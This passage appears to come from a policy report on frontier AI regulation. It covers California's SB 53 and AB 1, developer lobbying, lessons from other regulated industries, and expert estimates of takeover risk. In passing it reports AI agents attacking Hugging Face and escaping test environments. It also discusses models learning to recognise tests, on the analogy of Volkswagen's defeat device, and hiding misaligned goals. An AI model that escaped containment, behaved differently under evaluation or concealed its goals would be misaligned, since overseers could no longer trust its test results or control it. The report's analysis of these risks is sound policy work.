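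OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model. Still, no one has traced that much delay to SB 53 or the AI Act's safety duties. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which suggests that this was not an isolated decision.

### How developers tried to shape the rules

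OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026, a month after the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. The company may have changed its mind about the danger. It may also have expected tougher rules anyway and wanted a say in them, or wanted its rivals to have to spend more on safety, as the hack had already forced it to do. All three motives could lead to a good rule, but the last two give OpenAI a reason to favour requirements that it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

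The larger contest is over federal law. In June, OpenAI proposed a national framework for the most capable AI systems. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal appeared the day after a White House order on AI, and the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives had also just produced a draft bill. A company that offers lawmakers ready-made text at such a moment can influence the choices they consider.

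Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill did not require evaluators to hold a licence, and it let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

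That second condition would make the power to block a model hard to use, because the government would bear the burden of proof and would also have to show that the danger was imminent. A safety case puts that burden on the developer. A competing proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers, about five companies, to hire a licensed outside verifier for ongoing assessment.

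Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Others had already tried to override state law more broadly. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

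Developers have a fair argument for a single national standard, which would spare them duplicate reports. But that standard would have to be at least as demanding as the state laws it replaced. Otherwise it would remove existing duties and stop states from adding new ones.

### Whether a modest law leads to a stronger one

Some supporters of modest laws regard them as a first step, and California's experience seems to support this view. On 7 December 2026, fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would make that law much stricter. Mowshowitz describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement".

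| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in December 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | None compulsory | Embedded evaluators |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Provisions for emergency shutdown |
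| Recursive self-improvement | Not singled out | Not singled out | Treated as a catastrophic risk |

AB 1 builds on SB 53, so lawmakers did not have to create new definitions and a new reporting system. State officials had also seen SB 53's weaknesses firsthand. The California Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, sponsors AB 1. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which had noted the late narrowing of SB 53. The weak law helped partly because its failure was public, as the Hugging Face attack showed exactly which incidents it missed.

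But the attack itself may explain most of the change. In September 2026, Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that alarm over rogue AI had led California's governor to revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch". In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which included state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. The announcement cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments.

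California's legislature had also passed the stronger SB 1047 before SB 53 existed, and it was Newsom who changed his position after the incidents. If SB 53 had never passed, the same incidents might have led lawmakers to bring back SB 1047. One state's history is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The modest version spread more easily. New York's governor credited SB 53 as the basis for her state's law, and Illinois adopted similar requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the heaviest proposals for frontier models failed to gain support while more moderate ones became law. This supports starting with a modest bill when a stronger one cannot pass, but it does not show that the modest bill makes the stronger one easier to pass later.

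Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, called "foot in the door", in which people who agree to a small request may then be more willing to agree to a large one. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), Beaman and colleagues combined many experiments and found mixed evidence for the effect, with some results in the opposite direction. Even if the effect were reliable in individuals, it might not apply to a legislature, whose members answer to voters and lobbyists and may have been replaced since the first vote.

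The opposite worry is that a weak law ends the demand for more regulation, because politicians can say they have dealt with the problem. Sacks's response to the White House accord shows how even an unenforceable pact could have this effect. SB 53 did not have it in California, though it might have without the incidents of 2026. The danger would be greater with a weak federal law that overrode state laws. Under such a law, California could not have responded to the Hugging Face attack by proposing AB 1.

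AB 1, the successor to SB 53, still has to pass. Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 late in the process and could do the same to AB 1. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised the new bill, but they were speaking for themselves, and their employers could still lobby against it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign or veto it.

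## What other regulated industries show

The first AI laws are too new to measure their effect on harm. Older industries have kept records of pollution, bad loans, drug withdrawals and reactor outages for decades, and researchers have used these records to study rules that resemble the new AI laws. Little of this evidence comes from randomised trials like those in Gujarat. Researchers mostly compare companies covered by a rule with similar companies that aren't, or compare the same industry before and after the rule took effect, so each result depends on how good the comparison is.

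The choice of industries also skews the evidence. *Retrospective analyses are hard*, which examines American rules on toxic air pollution, describes most past evaluations of environmental rules as "accidents of convenience", done because a suitable data set existed. Most of the attention therefore goes to harms that are easy to count, rather than to a small chance of catastrophe, which is very hard to measure.

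### Plans to release fewer toxic chemicals

During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals and to publish reports on their progress. The laws did not set the size of the reductions or the methods for achieving them. SB 53 similarly requires AI developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, used records from about 31,000 factories to compare plants in these states with plants elsewhere. Plants that were required to plan reduced their toxic releases more, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the grant behind this research, reports that these plants reduced releases by 30 per cent more than plants without the duty.

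The main weakness is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them. Plants also report only the chemicals they use above a threshold amount. Suppose a plant reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals one year, then 495 pounds of only the first the next year. Its reported releases have fallen by about half. But if it merely reduced its use of the second chemical to just below the threshold, it might still release almost as much of it as before, and its total releases may have fallen by as little as half a per cent. Stavins and Miller report that up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants dropping below the thresholds.

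Some of the error cancels out in Bennear's comparison because plants in other states faced similar federal thresholds, so this does not mean that two fifths of the effect is false. But a planning duty may give a plant an extra reason to get below the threshold, and the error from that would not cancel out.

Companies can increase the danger when they avoid a regulatory threshold. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* cites a study in which some small firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site to escape a planning rule and stored some of them in unsafe conditions. The American AI laws have thresholds for compute and revenue. A developer that kept a dangerous model just under the compute limit would drop out of the official record, but the risk to the public would not fall.

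The benefits of planning may not last. The National Academies, citing Bennear and others, warn that they may be hard to sustain because planning becomes a paperwork exercise at some firms, which people in the offshore oil industry call "pencil-whipping". The benefits may also fade because factories find the cheap improvements when they first plan, leaving fewer to find later. This is less worrying because the factories keep the improvements they have already made.

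AI developers may keep finding easy improvements for longer than companies in other regulated industries, because each new model brings new faults. But their planning may also become routine paperwork sooner, since a company that releases a model every two months has to write many similar reports and can save time by copying the last one.

Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reviewed several other planning schemes and found effects that ranged from clearly positive to nonexistent. In a self-report survey of managers at 3,200 factories, those whose customers had required a formal environmental management system reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills than those without such a system. The two groups did not differ significantly on other measures.

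The roughly 300 metal finishing firms that joined a voluntary federal programme had reduced their environmental impact since 1992, but a researcher found that much of the improvement came before the programme began in 1998. It would be a mistake to credit the programme with that earlier improvement, just as it would be to credit SB 53 with the safety frameworks that developers published before it passed.

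Publishing information achieved less on its own. A study by Stavins, Miller and others of American chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001 found that plants required to report their releases were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology or close outdated equipment. The industry became cleaner mainly because new plants opened and old ones shut. Rules on the plants' customers, such as paper mills, hastened the closures by reducing demand for chlorine. If AI follows this pattern, public reports by developers will change little on their own.

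### Banks that see more of their supervisors

Banking offers the best evidence on close, continuing supervision, the model for the proposals for embedded evaluators. The US Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve regional districts whose boundaries date from 1913. Each regional office pays most attention to the largest banks in its own district. Bank sizes differ so much between districts that a bank near the top in one would be unremarkable in another. In 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion.

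*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) used these differences to separate the effect of supervision from that of size. It found that top-ranked banks received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. It compared these banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

The closely supervised banks had a 15 to 25 per cent lower share of non-performing loans (those on which borrowers have fallen behind). Their earnings were also steadier, and the difference in risk grew during downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. Hirtle and colleagues equate this to the protection from an additional 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital, the owners' money that absorbs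 losses.

The safer banks were just as profitable, and their loans and assets did not grow significantly more slowly. This matters for AI because developers often argue that close oversight would hold them back. But most earlier studies of bank examiners' strictness found that stricter standards went with slower loan growth or more cautious lending.

The study cannot show how supervision worked. It may have given a bank's own risk managers more influence over colleagues who wanted quick profits. Supervisors also see many banks, so they can pass on good practice. An evaluator who worked inside several AI developers could do the same, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

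But bank supervisors can restrict a bank's growth, dividends and mergers, and fine it if it ignores their concerns. Today's AI evaluators have no such powers, so the bank results are stronger evidence for using evaluators backed by a regulator with similar powers than for using evaluators alone.

Hirtle and colleagues work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks and benefits from evidence that supervision works. They also could not rule out other differences between the two groups, such as how much a bank had to lose if it failed. But their finding fits research that found banks took more risk and earned less after nearby supervisors' offices closed.

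A more serious limitation for AI is that the comparison left out the very largest banks, because no lower-ranked bank was similar enough. Those are the banks most like frontier developers in complexity and political influence.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how supervision can fail when a company grows quickly. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough to get them fixed. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors moved more slowly than the bank even though they had full access and legal powers, and AI developers change faster than banks do.

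Banks can also choose their supervisor to some extent, by switching between state and national charters. Earlier research that Hirtle and colleagues cite found that banks typically received a better rating after switching. An AI developer that could choose its evaluator or regulator would have the same opportunity to seek a more lenient one.

### Whether slower drug approval makes medicines safer

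A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so medicines are a natural case for studying the effects of delay before release. Review times have fallen substantially in recent decades. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let the FDA employ more reviewers, and the agency now gives more than half of new drugs a faster "priority" review.

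Drugs approved faster tend to have more safety problems later. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a finding that drugs with priority review were twice as likely as others to need revised labels after approval. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, drugs approved through accelerated pathways were 3.5 times as likely to receive a new boxed warning, the most serious kind the FDA requires. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that these pathways often let companies submit fewer and shorter trials, so some of the extra warnings probably result from limited evidence rather than rushed review.

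The comparison is also unfair to fast-tracked drugs, because the FDA gives priority to medicines that may offer a large improvement. The median priority drug gave patients 0.175 extra quality-adjusted life years (roughly nine weeks in full health), compared with a median of 0.007 (less than three days) for other drugs. A new type of medicine for a serious disease might produce more surprises however long the FDA spent reviewing it.

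*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a legal review deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. This suggests that rushing a decision does harm, though FDA staff disputed some of the underlying data.

*How safe are new drugs* found that 4.2 per cent of the drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, with no difference between the four five-year periods. But officials' ability to find problems changed. Reports of harmful reactions rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. A steady withdrawal rate could therefore hide a change in the quality of the original reviews.

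Half of all new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction, according to research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. Reviewing the same trial results for a few more months would not reveal a danger that appears only after years of use. In Gan's terms, waiting produces little safety knowledge unless someone runs new tests in the meantime.

From 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because its maker had not shown that it was safe. During the delay, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey's caution protected American children, but the decisive evidence came from countries that had already allowed the drug. A common rule that slowed every AI developer would leave no developer ahead for the others to learn from. Such a rule may still be the right choice, because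 an AI catastrophe might spread beyond the country that took the risk.

Delaying a drug that works also leads to deaths. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that the faster reviews funded by company fees saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. For an extreme upper bound on the harm, they attributed to faster reviews every year of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, about 56,000 in total. Even on that assumption, faster reviews saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as were lost.

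The calculation that favors quick drug approval depends on two features of medicines that frontier AI may lack. Each bad drug harms a limited number of people, and the authorities can withdraw it. If one AI mistake could kill millions and nobody could reverse it, a long run of benefits from quick approval might not make up for the harm.

### Nuclear power: higher costs and longer construction

Safety requirements helped to add years to the construction of American nuclear plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, regulators demanded changes to equipment, control rooms and training, some of which applied to plants that were already half built. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that American reactors completed after the accident typically took more than twice as long to build as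 those completed before it.

Regulation was not the only thing that changed between those two periods. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected, and high interest rates made it expensive to finish a plant. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) broke costs down by component and attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules caused only part of that increase.

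*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages at American nuclear plants fell after the Three Mile Island accident. The study has no comparison group of unaffected plants, so it cannot separate the effect of new rules from the effect of the industry's own alarm. But it covers reactors that were already running, so slower construction of other reactors cannot explain the improvement. The industry learned much more about safety from the accident and from operating experience than from the extra years that new plants spent under construction.

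Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They modelled what other power stations would have emitted in its place, so the figure does not directly measure the effects of regulation. Still, any rule that led a company to build a coal plant instead of a reactor probably caused deaths.

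A limit on AI would do similar harm if it replaced a careful developer with a careless one abroad. Otherwise, people would usually keep using last year's model, which is less useful but does not cause air pollution as the fossil fuels used instead of nuclear power do. The nuclear record is therefore more a warning about rules that make a technology permanently expensive than about a delay of a year or two.

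### Volkswagen's cars and the laboratory test

A company can pass a required test and still cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

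*The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (Alexander and Schwandt, 2022) compared American counties as their share of diesel cars built to cheat emissions tests changed. One more of these diesels per 1,000 cars was associated with a 2 per cent rise in fine-particle pollution and a 1.9 per cent rise in the rate of low birth weight. Buyers did not choose the cars at random, so other changes in the same counties could explain some of this. But the cars had official approval throughout, and parents and regulators could not have learned of the danger from their certificates.

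Rechecks like those in Gujarat would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions fraud, because repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the truth only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

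The prospect of large penalties did not deter Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. The scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion, but a manager who thought the chance of detection was 5 per cent would have calculated an expected loss of about €1.5 billion. Better detection might have deterred the company more cheaply than higher fines. Volkswagen also admitted the cheating within weeks of regulators refusing to approve its new cars, after months of questions had failed to get an admission. This is a reason to give an AI regulator the power to block a release.

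The problem could be worse with AI, because a model could learn to recognise tests without any engineer planning it, and so deceive its developer as well as the regulator. The equivalent of a road test is monitoring models during real work, including inside the company, where developers often use them first. Evaluators with access to training data and internal records would also have a better chance of learning why a model passed.

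### Smaller companies after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and limited what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

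The app store sells worldwide, so there is no natural comparison group and the estimate relies mainly on timing. Google was also tightening its own rules for apps in those years. Some of the lost apps may have had little value, or may have misused data in the way the law was meant to stop. The fall in new apps is more troubling, because nobody can know which of the missing apps would have become important.

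Investors also became more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones. After GDPR took effect, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the American trend, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 per cent. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The study also covers only the first months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest.

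The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, seems to have helped large technology suppliers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that a week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and concentration among those suppliers had risen by 17 per cent. By the end of 2018, websites were again using as many suppliers as before the law.

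Other kinds of regulation have also changed which companies survive. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared American workplaces after surprise safety inspections with matched workplaces. High fines reduced employment and made closure more likely, while low fines had the opposite effects. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* reports that firms may move new investment to places with looser rules, a form of leakage, although compliance is usually a small part of their costs. It concludes that the benefits of environmental rules to society are much larger than the costs of compliance.

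These side effects should be smaller under the current AI laws. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' data, whereas the American AI laws apply their most extensive duties only to large developers. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model does not have to write a safety framework. Removing the revenue threshold would reach small companies with dangerous models, but it would also bring back some of the GDPR's side effects.

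A regulator can make a requirement easier to meet without dropping it. When the American pipeline regulator extended its planning rules to hundreds of small gas utilities, many complained that they had too few engineers to comply. The agency responded with a computer program that helps small operators write their plans. An AI regulator could similarly give young companies standard tests, leaving only the interpretation of difficult results to specialists.

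### What the record supports, and why AI may differ

| Finding | Assumption it bears on | Effect on that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Factories with planning duties cut toxic releases more | A company that must study its risks will reduce them | Supports it, though the effect may fade |
| Factories dropped just below reporting thresholds | Reported improvements are real | Weakens it |
| Closely supervised banks had fewer bad loans and similar growth | Continuing access lowers risk without slowing a company much | Supports it where supervisors have real powers |
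| Faster drug approval went with more later warnings, but saved more life-years than it cost | Extra time before release is worth its price | Mixed |
| Running reactors became more reliable while new ones took longer to build | Delay itself produces safety knowledge | Weakens it |
| Volkswagen's cars passed the test and polluted on the road | A model that passes its tests is safe | Weakens it |
| New apps and investment fell after the GDPR | A rule affects large and small companies alike | Weakens it for laws without a size threshold |

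All the harms in these studies had already happened, most of them many times. The AI catastrophes that frontier laws address have not, so researchers would have to measure something that is supposed to predict them. The National Academies warn that fewer everyday injuries on an oil platform may have little bearing on the chance of an explosion. AI developers could likewise reduce the number of agents that escape from tests without making a rare, disastrous escape less likely.

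Regulators in older industries also had time to learn. Nearly 20 years after the American pipeline agency introduced its first planning rules, it was still struggling to hire people who could judge the plans and still adding detail to the requirements. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a regulator that took even two years to learn its job would be applying its lessons to models that companies no longer used.

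The small number of AI developers makes supervision easier. Britain and Norway have fewer than 500 offshore oil and gas facilities between them, so they can use expert staff who spend days on a platform or work alongside its operators. The American offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities and relies heavily on checklists. A state that supervised only five AI developers could watch all of them at least as closely as Britain and Norway watch their platforms.

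But an improvement that counts as a success across thousands of factories may not be enough for five AI developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If supervision cut the risk at every developer by a fifth, about as much as it cut bad loans at banks, the combined chance would still be 7.7 per cent.

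## What experts expect regulation to achieve

Every estimate of how much a rule would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe relies on judgement, because there are no past catastrophes to count. The best-known estimates come from a small group of researchers who already think the danger is severe, and larger panels give much lower estimates.

### Estimates of how far rules would cut the risk

Gan's figures of 75 and 40 per cent come from an example that Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used to illustrate mandatory safety cases. In it, outside assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if takeoff goes at full speed. With the law in force, the chance falls to around 40 per cent and the United States stays ahead of China. Lifland and colleagues offer the numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will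 be and how hard alignment is. They give no calculation for the 35-point drop.

Lifland and colleagues use the 40 per cent to set their monthly limit on risk, which averages roughly 1 per cent for each of three companies. This works if takeoff still lasts 18 months, because the total risk is then 42 per cent. But companies that have to prove their safety would probably take longer. Over 30 months the same limit would allow a total risk of 60 per cent, so a regulator would have to tighten it as development slowed. They concede that even 1 per cent is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

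The example also assumes that the assessors are competent. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which the same organisation published less than four months later, Westover (2026) doubts that anyone could do the job today, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and Westover expects that they would approve dangerous models. If the law has a one-in-four chance of working as in the example and otherwise changes nothing, the expected risk is 66 per cent rather than 40.

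A longer slowdown might achieve more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a verified deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the deal happens. The group drew on conversations with experts, tabletop exercises and writing a detailed scenario. Those methods can expose a step that would fail, but they can't show how often such plans succeed.

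Plan A, or something like it, has only an estimated 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. If the risk without a deal were 75 per cent, this chance of one would lower the overall risk by 3 to 12 percentage points.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) had earlier estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent with the most political will for precautions and 75 per cent with almost none. Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, so the similar figures are not independent confirmation. His scenarios also vary in how much developers choose to do, so only part of the difference in risk would come from a law.

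Others outside that group share this level of concern. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). He put it at 10 per cent for the next year alone. Both figures are estimates of the risk, not of how much a law would reduce it.

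### How many years safety research needs

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

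Some of this dispute is about how much risk to accept. In Gan's calibration, each year of safety research removes about 64 per cent of the remaining hazard. Ignoring the danger from models already in use, a 75 per cent risk would fall to 16 per cent after two years and to just under 1 per cent after five. A two-year delay would therefore "greatly reduce" the risk without making it very small. Gan's rate is an assumption, but it shows how two people could share a view of alignment research and still want very different delays.

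Amodei expects to learn a great deal from the misbehaviour that today's models display openly, but Kokotajlo of AI Futures fears failures that stay hidden. A capable model with the wrong goals might realise this and conceal it until it no longer needed to. If he is right, quick fixes to visible faults are poor evidence that the rest of the model is sound. He also expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Each restart takes time, as do safety measures that slow training.

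How much AI can speed up the research matters even more. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He thinks a few years could plausibly be enough with a vast number of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers, but developers would first have to make those AIs trustworthy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will also be enough for much stronger ones. Mowshowitz adds that only this belief could justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI while urging others to be careful. Amodei may be right, but he has a large stake in the answer.

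The rule Amodei describes in most detail would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a significantly better model may help to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if kept up throughout takeoff. Most of a year's delay would have to come from other measures, and Amodei's outline does include a separate principle on pacing.

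Whether a longer delay needs a treaty depends on how fast China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues think it would take China about a year if the United States halted completely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about China catching up, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. As AI does more of the research, research speed depends more on compute, so a country with far more compute could slow down for a while and still pull ahead later. This advantage depends partly on export controls, which could fail.

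### The case against slowing down

Some critics think a delay would leave the world worse off even if the danger is real. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would probably be a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development, and expects governments to try it, but complains that nobody has settled how that would work in practice, which lets supporters claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

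wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause might never end. Recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and investors who took fright would be hard to win back. A pause would then probably bring on an "AI winter", and wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

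That objection is strongest against a complete halt. A compute-share cap would leave most chips available to serve paying customers, which should reassure investors. The argument also depends on the risk being moderate, and is much easier to accept if the risk is 5 per cent than if it is 75 per cent.

Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But none of the estimates above puts the probability of destruction at 100%, and a law could do more good than harm even if the probability were much lower than that.

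### What larger panels forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a wider range of people: AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of accurate prediction. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

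In a later wave, in May and June 2026, experts answered questions about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

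| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts expect rapid progress to multiply the long-run risk by five. Many of them reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is the main premise of the delay pathway. But the experts were not asked about regulation. Progress might be slow because the technology proved difficult, and a law that delayed very capable AI by a year would not produce the slow scenario.

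The forecasts also reflect whatever regulation each forecaster already expected. Some panellists thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The 10 per cent is therefore not a forecast for a world without regulation. It is also not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent, which is the chance of AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, whether or not people die.

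The gap is still large enough that two people who agree on how well a rule works could disagree on whether to pass it. If mandatory safety cases reduced the hazard by the same proportion as in the AI Futures example, a 10 per cent risk would fall to about 4 per cent. That is a reduction of six percentage points instead of 35, for a law that might cost just as much.

LEAP's forecasts for smaller disasters are much higher. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the causes. These forecasts suggest that laws written around catastrophes of 50 deaths, such as California's, address something experts think likely.

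Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts' median forecast was 25 per cent by 2028 and 75 per cent by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because the models were already available.

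The release forecast is one of the few here that can soon be checked. Its accuracy would be little evidence that forecasts of extinction-scale disasters are reliable, because superforecasters earned their reputation on events that happen often enough for forecasts to be scored. The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some panellists may have changed their minds since.

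MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over several rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. The list ranges from weapons to discrimination and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" covers much more than mass death.

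Few surveys cover particular rules. In one, 76 specialists rated how effective they thought 27 safety measures would be, but such ratings do not show how much risk a measure removes. Only about 8 per cent worked in industry, so few had first-hand knowledge of how a developer would carry out the measures. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found its participants divided over what role limits based on training compute should play and how many thresholds there should be. All the laws described at the start use a training-compute threshold to decide which models they cover.

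### The employees' letter

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and IFP later counted more than 1,300. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It calls for the ability to slow down but leaves open whether and when to use it, so someone could sign it and still oppose a limit on development speed that applied only to American companies.

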